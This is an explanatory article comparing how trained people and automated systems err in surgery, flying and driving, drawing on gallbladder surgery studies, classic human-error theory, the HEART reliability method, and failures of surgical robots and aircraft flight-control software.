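# Human and machine error in skilled tasks: where each comes from and how error rates compare

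## What counts as an error, and the tasks compared

Both people and machines make errors in surgery, flying and driving. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied the errors of trained people for decades. Research on the errors of machines that do parts of the same work is newer, and research comparing the two is more recent still.

Gallbladder removal shows why the comparison is hard. The surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, the short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Suppose a surgeon at the end of a night on call clips the main bile duct, mistaking it for the cystic duct, and a robot in another hospital causes the same injury because the tissue looks unlike the examples it was trained on.

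The robot's case is invented but plausible. In *ImitateCholec*, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe recording training examples for a surgical robot on pig organs. They left out about one organ in ten because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A robot trained on those recordings has no example of a crossed artery to learn from.

A colleague who confirms the anatomy before the cut would help in both hospitals. The other remedies would help only the surgeon or only the robot. The surgeon needs sleep and a better rota, and the robot needs training examples that include crossed arteries, which the surgeon already knows about.

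### Error, failure, harm and recovery

An error is an action or omission that departs from what the task requires, whether or not harm follows. A failure is an attempt at a step or the whole task that does not reach its goal. Harm is injury to a person. A recovered error is one that a person or part of the machine corrects before it leads to failure or harm.

These give different counts for the same hour of work. In an imaginary gallbladder removal, the surgeon grasps at the gallbladder, misses and grasps again. She starts to cut in the wrong layer of tissue and goes back. She brings the clip applier around two tubes at once, notices and withdraws it. Without noticing, she sets one clip at a slant, which holds, and another too loosely. Two days later the loose clip slips off and bile leaks into the patient's abdomen. The gallbladder is also so inflamed that she leaves part of it behind.

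That makes five errors, three of them recovered. There are two failures, since the duct did not stay closed and the gallbladder did not come out whole, and one harm, the leak. Leaving part of the organ was not an error, because Alvarez Tiburcio, Gonzalez Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, list partial removal among the accepted ways to end a difficult operation. *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays* uses the US Institute of Medicine's definitions to explain that errors do not always cause injury and that injury can occur without error.

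Published scales divide errors differently. In Satava's 2005 scale, which *Morbidity Assessment in Surgery* adapts, grade I is an error without consequence, grade II is one the surgeon recognises and corrects at once, and grade III is an unrecognised error with a serious consequence.

Aviation and surgery differ in which errors they call inconsequential. In aviation, an error becomes operationally inconsequential if the crew catches it and deals with it in time, according to SKYbrary's *Threat and Error Management (TEM) in Flight Operations*. Surgical raters often use the definitions used in *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Humm, Peckham-Cooper and colleagues, 2023), which class an error as consequential if correcting it lengthened the operation beyond acceptable limits, even when the patient came to no harm. The same corrected error could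 therefore be classed as inconsequential in a cockpit and consequential in an operating theatre.

People can also notice an error and still fail to recover from it. In an example from SKYbrary, a crew selects the wrong approach in the flight computer and discovers the mistake in good time. Both pilots then become occupied with reprogramming the computer, although they could fly the right track by hand. The aircraft crosses its intended path, descends late and ends up in an unstable approach. SKYbrary calls this an undesired aircraft state, meaning that the safety margin has shrunk but the crew can still restore it. An outcome, such as a runway overrun, can't be reversed.

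### Error rates and their denominators

An error rate is the number of errors divided by a stated count of opportunities for error, such as operations, steps, flights or miles. It depends heavily on which denominator is used and who counts the errors.

Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues had expert surgeons review videos of 106 keyhole gallbladder removals from Veracruz, Mexico. The reviewers used Observational Clinical Human Reliability Analysis (OCHRA), a scoring method that sorts errors into ten types, from a step not done to a step done on the wrong object. They found 705 errors, or 6.7 per operation. The paper also reports this as errors in about 22% of 3,180 "steps".

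The steps total exactly 30 per operation, which equals the number of phases scored (three) times the number of error types (ten). The 22% may well be a share of boxes on a form, then, rather than of the surgeon's hand movements. If so, it can't be meaningfully compared with a robot's error rate per movement.

Counting harm in the same 106 operations gives a very different result, with one bowel injury and no bile duct injury. The paper cites a published bile duct injury rate of 0.3% to 0.7%, so 106 operations should produce fewer than one on average, and finding none is little evidence of how safe these surgeons were.

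The randomised trial *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors* scored the same operation with a method from the same family and found 92 errors in 99 videos, about one-seventh of the Mexican rate. The surgeons in Veracruz were probably not seven times worse, since the trial took day-case patients, while the Mexican series included emergencies and badly inflamed gallbladders. The reviewers also seem to have looked for different things. Three-quarters of the trial's errors were faults in carrying out a step, while most of those in Veracruz were repeated or extra steps, though the Veracruz paper's percentages do not add up and can be relied on only to show which kind was more common. Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues suggest that some of the extra steps were sensible adaptations to difficult anatomy, in which case they were hardly errors.

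Surgeons can report different numbers of errors even when they watch the same videos. Humm and colleagues gave nine recordings to ten surgeons of varying seniority, who reported 907 errors in total. Two of the surgeons reported 357 of these, and the researchers excluded their reports as outliers. The other eight reported 550, an average of between seven and eight per surgeon per video. Junior and senior surgeons found similar numbers of errors but explained them differently. For a burn, trainees mostly recorded too much force, depth or time, while consultants mostly recorded the wrong direction.

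### Skilled tasks, and execution as distinct from decision

A skilled task is one that people do well only after training and practice. Part of it is deciding what to do, and part is execution, which means carrying out what one has decided. The World Health Organization's definition of error, quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, has both halves: a planned action that goes wrong, or a wrong plan. (Psychologists divide these further into slips, lapses and mistakes.)

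In gallbladder surgery, the decisions include which tube is the cystic duct and whether the view is clear enough to cut. The standard for that view, the "critical view of safety", requires surgeons to clear away tissue until they can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. The Veracruz teams reached a satisfactory view in 58 of 106 operations. Placing the clip is execution. The tired surgeon at the start may have executed this step perfectly but chosen the wrong duct.

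The distinction matters for machines because many of them do some of the execution and leave the decisions to a person. Their error rates therefore cover only part of the task, while a surgeon's or pilot's usually covers all of it.

### Three kinds of machine

Scripted automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. A classic autopilot holds the heading and height that the pilot sets. It measures the difference between the set value and the actual one and moves the controls to reduce it. It responds the same way to the same inputs. When it does something unwanted, the cause may be a broken part, a rule that does not fit the situation or a wrong setting. SKYbrary classifies using the wrong automation mode as a crew error.

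Teleoperated machines copy a person's movements. Most surgical robots in use are teleoperated, including the da Vinci, the best established. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes how a surgeon at a console moves a pair of controls and the arms over the patient follow, with the movements scaled down and hand tremor filtered out. The machine can add faults, but a clip on the wrong duct is usually the surgeon's error.

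Press reports often blur this distinction. In July 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego removed gallbladders from pigs with humanoid robots. Hindustan Times' *Meet 'Surgie'* credits the robot with the surgery in its headline and mentions only further down that a surgeon, Shanglei Liu, operated it remotely. Cockerill's *World First* (2026) has a similar headline, but its summary mentions the surgeons.

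This confusion can also spoil comparisons of error rates. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, note that robotic-assisted gallbladder removal grew more than 30-fold in the United States in a decade, and they cite evidence that bile duct injuries are more common with it than with ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons operated in both groups, using different tools, so this evidence does not show that robots do worse than surgeons. Critics of the finding attribute the difference to surgeons still learning to use the robotic tools.

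Autonomous learned systems choose their own movements using a rule learned from data rather than written by an engineer. Not all autonomous systems are learned. In 2022, a Johns Hopkins University robot called STAR operated autonomously on a live pig, but according to The Robot Report, it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid, predetermined plan. That makes it closer to an autopilot than to the group's next system.

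### How a learned system gets its rule

Hansen and colleagues describe the training data for the newer system, SRT-H, meaning the examples it learned from. Two research assistants, neither of them a clinician, operated a da Vinci research robot from its console after instruction from a surgical resident. They repeated each of 17 small tasks in the clipping and cutting part of the operation many times, such as grasping the gallbladder or placing the first clip. The computer recorded the camera images and instrument positions 30 times a second. The assistants produced over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all.

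During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's output for each recorded image is close to what the demonstrator did next. (Other systems learn from rewards, which are scores for good results, and need no demonstrator.) The result is a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into arm movements. People can't look up how a policy will handle a particular situation, such as a crossed artery, as they could with a written rule. They have to test it in that situation.

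SRT-H has two policies. The high-level policy maps images of the scene to an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The low-level policy turns the instruction and the images into movement. Some demonstrations deliberately start from a faulty position so that the training data include recoveries.

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the system on eight gallbladders outside the body that were not in the training data, and it completed all eight without human help. It therefore had no failures, but that doesn't mean it made no errors. Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show the clip applier heading for both tubes at once, or overshooting, before a correction brings it back.

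Recovery matters here because small risks add up over a long procedure. If each of the 17 tasks in an operation had a 1% chance of failing for good, independently of the others, the operation would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%, chance of at least one such failure.

Axel Krieger, whose group built both robots, compared STAR to a car on a carefully mapped route and the new system to one that can take "any road, in any condition". The second comparison is overstated, because some organs were missing from the training data.

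### How far each task is automated in 2026

Surgeons still perform gallbladder removals in hospitals, often with a teleoperated tool. *Evolving surgical teams*, a review from May 2026, describes surgical robots as still under direct clinician control, with limited automation of single tasks. Its examples come mainly from bone and brain surgery, where some robots guide an instrument along a preset path or keep it inside a safety boundary. Nordqvist (September 2026) describes the same situation in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*.

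Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, disagrees. He uses a scale from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where a robot needs no supervision. He places robot-assisted surgery at level 4, where the robot makes the decisions and a human supervises. His article is an opinion column, and the autonomous gallbladder removal he cites appears to be the Johns Hopkins work, which covered the clipping and cutting and was done on dead tissue. The review is the better guide to the machines hospitals use.

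In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a system steered the camera by itself while surgeons performed complete kidney removals in live pigs.

Airline flying has been heavily automated for much longer, mostly by scripted systems. The autopilot and flight computer fly most of a typical route, and at suitably equipped airports they can land the aircraft. Passenger airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit to set these systems up, watch them and take over when needed. SKYbrary cites observations that as much as 70% of what crews do may be related to countermeasures against error, such as checklists, briefings and cross-checks.

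Of the tasks compared, driving varies most in how much of the work the machine does. A person drives most cars, many of which have software that can hold the lane and the distance to the car in front while the driver keeps watch. Some cities also have driverless taxis, which rely heavily on learned systems to recognise what is around them. Jacobs points out that a driverless car has no driver to answer for the safety of passengers and other road users. The car also has to recover from errors itself, since there is no driver to do it.

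## How trained people come to err

Most modern accounts of human error build on the work of three authors. Donald Norman, an American psychologist, explained in 1981 how people do things they did not intend. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described in 1983 how people control their actions in familiar and unfamiliar situations. James Reason, a British psychologist, combined the two accounts in 1990 and extended them from individual operators to the organisations that employ them.

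Psychologists call it a slip when someone carries out a right plan wrongly, a lapse when they forget a step, and a mistake when the plan itself is wrong. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a book chapter, gives medical examples. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake.

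### How habits produce slips

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and the rest from other researchers and accident reports. He explains them with schemas, organised pieces of memory that each control a stretch of action. An intention, such as driving home, is the top-level schema, and it activates lower-level schemas for steering, braking and following the route. Each of these runs when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough. A very active schema can run even when the match is poor.

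A slip can start in three places. People can form an intention too vaguely, as when someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup of the same size. A schema can become active when it shouldn't, or lose its activation too early, as when someone opens the refrigerator and forgets why. And a schema can run at the wrong moment or fail to run at all.

Norman calls it a capture error when a familiar habit replaces the intended action. His example is a drive to the fish store, which follows his route home except for one deviation. If the schema for the deviation is not active enough when he reaches the point where the routes separate, he follows the usual route and arrives home without fish.

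He also describes mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right in a different situation. Aircraft autopilots make these errors easy to commit, because the meaning of a button or display can depend on the autopilot's mode.

Norman's collection shows what kinds of slip exist but not how common each kind is, because people don't report slips they never notice and, as he admits, many of his examples fit more than one category. Reason's interest in the subject began with a slip of his own. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) retells how he was making tea in the early 1970s when the cat wanted feeding, and he put cat food in the teapot.

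### Three levels of control

Norman deliberately left out bad decisions. Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) covered both decisions and their execution by distinguishing three levels at which people control their actions.

At the skill-based level, movements run smoothly without conscious attention, as in cycling or handwriting, and people usually can't describe how they do it. At the rule-based level, a person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored rule for it, learned from experience, a colleague or written instructions. People can usually state the rule. At the knowledge-based level, no rule fits, so the person has to set a goal, reason from a mental model of how the thing works, and test possible plans mentally or by trial and error.

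The same piece of information can play a different part at each level. A driver who steers by the edge of the road uses it as a continuous signal. An operator who sees a gauge pass a mark and starts the matching procedure treats the reading as a sign, a cue for a known action. When no procedure fits, the operator has to treat the reading as a symbol, evidence about the state of the machine, to work out what is happening. Rasmussen thought people find this last shift difficult, and he illustrated it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator told Congress that he had read a high water level as too much water in the system, because that was the interpretation given in the emergency procedure, but the reactor was losing water. Another testified that the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for their situation.

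Reason's *Human Error* (1990) assigns slips and lapses to the skill-based level of performance, and mistakes to the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Skill-based errors may be numerous, but people perform so many routine actions that only a small share go wrong. Mistakes are fewer but occur in a larger share of the situations that require problem solving. People usually catch their own slips quickly, but they often need someone else to point out a mistake because their actions match their plan.

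So an error rate per action and an error rate per problem can point in opposite directions for the same person.

### One gallbladder operation at all three levels

Suppose a surgeon who has removed several hundred gallbladders usually clips the cystic duct on both sides and cuts between the clips. Today she wants an X-ray of the bile ducts first, so she should clip only the gallbladder side and make a small opening for the dye. A nurse asks her a question at that moment, and from habit she places the remaining clips and cuts. This is a skill-based slip, like Norman's drive home. If she had forgotten the X-ray altogether, it would be a lapse. A reviewer watching the video could not tell which had happened.

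At the rule-based level, a surgeon removing a gallbladder follows the rule that the tube leading into its neck is the cystic duct. This is a good rule, but severe inflammation can pull the main bile duct up against the gallbladder, so that the main duct seems to lead into it. The rule then fits what she sees, and she clips the wrong tube. Reason describes this as misapplying a good rule after missing the signs against it. People can also apply a bad rule, like the technician before the Clapham rail disaster who habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Or they can fail to apply a good one, as when a surgeon cuts without first getting the critical view of safety.

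Suppose she has cut the tube and finds another where she expected none. She has no rule for this, so she has to reason from anatomy. The second tube could be an extra duct, which some people have, or she could have just cut the main duct. The first explanation fits what she already believes, so she clips the second tube too. Reason lists confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view, among the typical failures at the knowledge-based level.

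*Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* reports that Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries from keyhole operations and concluded that they came mainly from a visual illusion rather than from a lack of skill, knowledge or judgement. Even surgeons who noticed something irregular did not correct the error. Because the analysis covered only injuries, it can't show how often surgeons had the same illusion and recovered from it.

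It is also unclear where an illusion belongs in the scheme. Reason's chapter classes misidentification with slips and lapses, as when a train driver sees a red signal as green because it has always been green at that spot. But the surgeon cut the tube she meant to cut, so the cut was part of a wrong plan and therefore a mistake. Careful researchers could classify the same 252 injuries either as slips and lapses or as mistakes.

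Rasmussen later argued, in *The role of error in organizing behaviour*, that errors can't be studied as a separate category of behaviour, because the processes that produce them also produce successful work. That seems right about causes, but categories of error are still useful for choosing remedies, since steadier hands would not help a surgeon who has misread the anatomy.

### What practice removes and what it adds

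Rasmussen's levels correspond to the stages of learning that the psychologist Paul Fitts had described earlier. A beginner thinks through each step. With practice, the beginner learns rules for the steps and then performs them automatically. Practice removes many mistakes because an experienced surgeon has a rule for situations that a trainee would have to think through. It also makes movements more accurate and frees attention for the rest of the operation.

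A drawback of skill is that a well-learned routine runs without supervision. Reason's chapter calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled, and estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. These intrusions are most likely when a person has changed a plan, or something in familiar surroundings has changed, and the person is not paying attention when the new action should begin. Beginners are not prone to them because they have no strong habit yet.

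In 1982, a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. He had taken a route he normally drove in a single-decker. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

Paying closer attention all the time would not prevent every error, because conscious checking can cause errors too. It disrupts habitual movements, as anyone can find out by thinking about their feet while running downstairs. After an interruption, a person checking their place in a task may think they are further along than they are and skip a step, or think they are less far along and repeat one.

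Surgical injuries don't decline steadily with experience either. *Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* notes that they happen to experienced and competent surgeons, although inexperience raises the risk. It cites a Swedish study in which surgeons were most likely to injure the duct between their 25th and 100th operative cholangiogram, an X-ray of the bile ducts. Overconfidence is one possible reason. Another is that hospitals supervise beginners closely and give them easier patients, so surgeons' cases get harder just as the supervision ends.

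### How fatigue acts

Fatigue is a performance-shaping factor, a condition that changes how likely a person is to err. Reason writes that stressors such as fatigue, fear, heat and noise make an error more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

In 1982 the Swiss sleep researcher Alexander Borbély described two processes that largely determine how sleepy a person is. Pressure to sleep builds up with every hour awake and falls during sleep. Separately, the body clock raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours, with the low point in the early morning. Both processes make a surgeon sleepy if she has been up since seven and operates at four the next morning. A pilot who slept well during the day and flies at four is affected mainly by the body clock. People who have just woken, such as a surgeon called from bed, are also groggy for a while.

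Tired people respond almost normally much of the time, but there are moments when they respond very late or not at all. Sleep researchers call these gaps "lapses", a word that can also mean forgotten steps. As sleepiness increases, the gaps become longer and more frequent, and performance becomes slower on average and more variable.

The effect of a gap in attention depends on whether the person or the task sets the pace, as Williams, Lubin and Goodnow argued in *Impaired Performance with Acute Sleep Loss* (1959). When people can work at their own speed, they tend to slow down and stay accurate. When the task sets the pace, they can't wait for the gap to pass, and they miss things. A tired surgeon can pause before each cut in an uneventful gallbladder operation, but not when an artery starts to bleed. A pilot close to the runway has very little opportunity to pause, and a driver on a motorway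 has not much more.

In self-paced work such as surgery, fatigue may at first slow people down without causing more errors. A study that counts only errors would then find that tired surgeons do as well as rested ones, even though the tired surgeons may be using up time they would need if something went wrong.

Fatigue may also make capture errors more likely. On Norman's account, a person needs attention at the point where a planned action departs from a habit. A lapse in attention there would let the habit continue in place of the planned action.

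### How stress and startle act

Strong emotion narrows attention. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that as people become more aroused, they use fewer of the cues around them. A little narrowing can help, because people tend to drop irrelevant cues first, but further narrowing makes them miss cues they need. A surgeon facing sudden bleeding may watch the bleeding point so closely that she no longer notices how near her clip applier is to the main bile duct.

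Worry also takes up working memory, the small store people use to hold and combine information while they think. The psychologist Michael Eysenck and his colleagues argued that anxious people often compensate by trying harder, so their effort rises before their accuracy falls. Knowledge-based reasoning should suffer most, because it depends on holding several possibilities in mind at once. Practised movements need little working memory, but anxiety can disturb them too if it makes people pay attention to how they are moving.

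A loud noise or violent jolt sets off the startle reflex within a fraction of a second. The eyes blink, the muscles tense and the heart rate jumps. The reflex is over quickly, but clear thinking can take longer to return. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened, and a silent instrument can cause it. Pilots can get both together when an autopilot disconnects with an alarm, and French investigators cited startle as a factor in the 2009 crash of Air France 447. The combination is especially bad because the pilot has to work out what is happening when it is hardest to think.

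### The inverted-U claim

Textbooks often summarise the effect of stress on performance with a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Performance is poor when people are barely aroused, best when they are moderately aroused, and poor again when they are highly aroused. The peak is supposed to come at lower arousal for difficult tasks. The curve is named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* in 1908.

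Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to choose a white passage over a black one by giving them an electric shock whenever they entered the black one. They varied the strength of the shock and changed the lighting to make the passages easier or harder to tell apart, then counted how many trials the mice took to learn the habit. When the passages were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks produced faster learning throughout the range tested. When they were harder to tell apart, a shock of intermediate strength worked best, and the best strength fell as the difficulty rose.

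Yerkes and Dodson measured how fast a few mice learned in each condition. They did not measure arousal or test how well a trained animal performed something it already knew. Later psychologists replaced shock strength with motivation, then with arousal and stress, and replaced learning with performance in general. Karl Halvor Teigen traced these substitutions in *Yerkes-Dodson: A Law for All Seasons* (1994).

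A deeper problem with applying the inverted-U curve to surgeons and pilots is that arousal has no single measure. Heart rate, sweating and brain activity don't always rise together, so it is unclear what should go on the horizontal axis. Without an independent measure, the curve fits almost any result. If a surgeon improves under pressure, we can say she started to the left of the peak, and if she gets worse, to the right. In some laboratory studies, a middle dose of a stimulating brain chemical gives the best attention or memory, and Easterbrook's idea that arousal narrows attention offers a reason why some arousal might help. An inverted U is therefore plausible for some tasks, but we still can't say how much stress is best for removing a gallbladder.

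### Latent conditions

The causes described so far act on the person doing the task. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasts looking for forgetfulness and inattention in the nurse or surgeon (the "person approach") with looking at the conditions they work in (the "system approach").

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, separated active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and rule violations that have an immediate bad effect, usually made by front-line staff. Latent failures, which he later called latent conditions, are earlier decisions whose harmful effects stay hidden until something else triggers them. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff make most of these decisions. One example is a night rota that leaves a surgeon tired.

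In Reason's account of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the active failure was the crew leaving harbour with the bow doors open. The latent conditions were overwork, too few staff, and pressure from management to keep to a tight schedule.

Managers can create such conditions without being careless. Reason points out that spending on production brings quick, visible results, while the best result of spending on safety is that no accident happens. Chance also plays a large part in accidents, so a company can reduce its safety margin for years without realizing it.

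Keyhole surgery has latent conditions built into its design. *Two Case Reports of Biliary Tract Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists several, including the flat image on the screen and the surgeon's inability to feel the tissue by hand. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* puts the rate of bile duct injury in keyhole surgery at three times that in open surgery, despite better training, instruments and imaging. The same profession performs both kinds of surgery, which suggests that working conditions account for part of the gap, although the patients may also differ.

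The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. It found 387 root causes and classed 52% as human performance problems, 33% as design faults and 7% as manufacturing faults. From these figures, Reason concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made and that operators had started only about 8%.

The 8% should be treated with caution because it depends on which errors are attributed to operators. Reason seems to have counted only "failure to follow procedures", which made up 16% of the human performance problems, since 16% of 52% is about 8%. Lack of knowledge or training made up another 18%, or about 9% of all causes. Attributing those problems to the operators rather than the training department could have doubled his figure.

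British railway studies described in Reason's chapter found that a large share of the cases in which trains passed a red signal happened at relatively few signals. This suggests that those signals were hard to see or badly placed. If careless drivers were the main cause, the cases should be spread across the routes those drivers worked.

Reason compared latent failures to germs that live in the body without causing illness until some other stress arrives. He warned that the comparison was "far from being a workable theory" and would be of little value if people could find latent failures only after an accident. The warning still applies to his better-known Swiss cheese model, in which hazards pass through holes that happen to line up in several slices. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* observes that an investigator's starting model shapes the analysis and therefore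 its results. For example, an investigator who expects to find a bad rota will probably find one, because most hospitals have some problem with their rota.

### Turning the theory into numbers

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know roughly how often its operators will err, and they estimate this with methods called human reliability analysis. One of the most widely used in Britain is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams developed in the mid-1980s.

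The analyst first splits the job into tasks and gives each a nominal error probability, the chance of error under good conditions. Next comes a list of performance-shaping factors, which HEART calls error-producing conditions. Each has a multiplier, which is the most that the condition can raise the probability. The analyst judges what proportion of that full effect applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

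error probability = nominal value × product of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion of effect + 1]

Suppose a technician resets a machine between two operations, following a written procedure with some checking. HEART's nominal value for this type of task is 0.003, or three errors in a thousand attempts. The technician is slightly rushed and fairly new:

| Condition | Multiplier | Proportion of effect | Resulting factor |
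|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.1 | (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.5 | (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2 |

The estimate is 0.003 × 2 × 2 = 0.012, or about one error in 83 attempts. Either removing the time pressure or sending someone fully experienced would halve it.

HEART gives little weight to the technician's state of mind and body. The commonly reproduced version of Williams's table has a multiplier of 1.3 for high emotional stress and 1.1 for disturbed sleep. At full effect, the two together would raise the estimate only from 0.012 to about 0.017, while being slightly rushed would double it to 0.024. Having to use the opposite of one's usual technique has a multiplier of 6, which fits what Norman and Reason found about strong habits.

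Williams took his multipliers from published research on human performance, but he never fully released the data behind them, so others can't check why the values for stress and sleep are so low. The values may be low because people compensate for mild fatigue by slowing down. If so, fatigue creates a shortage of time, but HEART multiplies the two effects as if they were independent. The multiplication can also produce a probability above 1, which is impossible. For example, a task with a nominal value of 0.003 and the full effects of time shortage (11), an opposite technique (6), misjudged risk (4) and inexperience (3) gets an error probability of about 2.4.

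Barry Kirwan and colleagues ran the best-known test of HEART in 1997. They asked 30 practising analysts to estimate error probabilities for tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. Ten used HEART, and the others used one of two rival methods. Most analysts' estimates correlated with the true rates, and roughly seven in ten estimates fell within a factor of ten of them. No method clearly beat the others. Kirwan considered the estimates reasonably accurate, and they are probably accurate enough for deciding which tasks in a plant need attention first.

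An estimate that is accurate only to within a factor of ten is too coarse for comparing a person with a machine. If the technician's estimated error rate is 0.012, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 800 to one in 8. A robot that failed once in 100 attempts could be much better or much worse than the technician. More recent methods have not solved this problem. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, still list scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations. A human baseline therefore has to come from counting people's errors on the task itself.

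## How automated systems come to err

Machines don't get tired or startled, so HEART's multipliers for disturbed sleep and emotional stress don't apply to them. Errors in scripted automation usually come from wrong requirements, software defects, failed sensors or worn parts. Learned systems can have all of these faults, because they also rely on computers and mechanical parts, but learning adds other sources of error.

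### Faults of scripted automation

Engineers begin by writing requirements for what the machine should do, but software can meet every requirement and still cause harm. Suppose the engineers of a bone-cutting robot require it to keep its saw inside a boundary on a scan of the patient's leg, but not to check whether the leg has moved since the scan. If the leg has moved, the robot will follow its instructions exactly and cut in the wrong place.

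A program has a software defect when it departs from its requirements, for example because a programmer typed a limit in feet that the requirements gave in metres. Testers can find such defects by comparing the program with its requirements, but this comparison won't reveal a wrong requirement, because the program meets it.

An automated system can follow a good rule and still act wrongly if a sensor fails. If an autopilot's height sensor reads 200 feet too high, the autopilot will hold the aircraft 200 feet below the height the pilot set. Sensor faults can also combine with design faults, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor failed.

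Parts also break and wear out. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, summarises Alemzadeh and colleagues' analysis of 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. About 76% of the reports concerned device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of reports, electricity arced from an instrument in 10.5%, and an instrument activated unintentionally in 8.6%. System and software errors made up only 5.0%. *When seconds matter*, another review, describes stuck needle drivers and detached scissor tips. It also describes failures of the whole robot, such as a lost connection between the surgeon's console and the arms, which can force the team to finish the operation another way.

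Hardware problems were also the most common kind of adverse event in robot-assisted hip replacement. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, counted 546 events in FDA reports from 2017 to 2021 and classed 304 of them as hardware failures during the operation.

These figures probably understate the share of software faults. Staff can see a broken scissor tip, but they may not know whether a damaged cable or a software fault made an instrument activate by itself.

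### Flipped bits and shared faults

An incident on an Airbus A320 shows how hard it can be to assign a fault to one source. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command from the crew. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records.

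The suspected cause was the elevator and aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Airbus (2025) announced a month later that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor, a change engineers call a single event upset. The same program can then produce a different output from the same sensor readings.

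The particle can't be the whole explanation, since aircraft computers are supposed to tolerate such upsets. Daniels explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that designers protect against them mainly with redundancy. In one common arrangement, three channels make the same calculation and a voter outputs the majority answer. Suppose each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of an upset in a given hour. The vote can go wrong only if at least two channels have an upset in that hour, which has about a three in a million chance of happening.

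That calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If all three run a program with the same defect, they can produce the same wrong answer, which the voter will then accept.

Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version of the A320 computer's software, which suggests that the newest version had weakened some protection. Daniels suspects that it contained a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, but he says this is a guess. If he is right, the fault could be a wrong requirement, if nobody asked for a cross-check, or a defect, if the programmers left out one that was requested. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the UN's civil aviation agency, attributes the weakness to the combination of software and hardware. American investigators had not finished their work when Daniels wrote in May 2026.

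The same weakness was present in some 6,000 jets, over half of all A320-family aircraft, according to industry sources cited in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). A software fault can affect every machine that runs the program, whereas a surgeon's slip affects one patient. But airlines could correct this fault across the fleet by changing the software, and there is no equivalent way to rid thousands of surgeons of a bad habit.

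### Specification error

To train a learned system, designers choose a number for the computer to make as small as possible, called a loss, or one to make as large as possible, called a reward. They would like the loss to include everything that matters, but they can usually measure only some of what matters. A specification error occurs when a system achieves a low loss and still gives a wrong result.

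Let L be the true loss, which includes everything people would want to avoid, and let S be the loss the designers specified. Let p be the policy the system learned and p* the policy with the lowest true loss. The amount by which the system falls short of the best policy is then:

L(p) − L(p*) = [L(p) − S(p)] + [S(p) − S(p*)] + [S(p*) − L(p*)]

This always holds, because S(p) and S(p*) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancel out.

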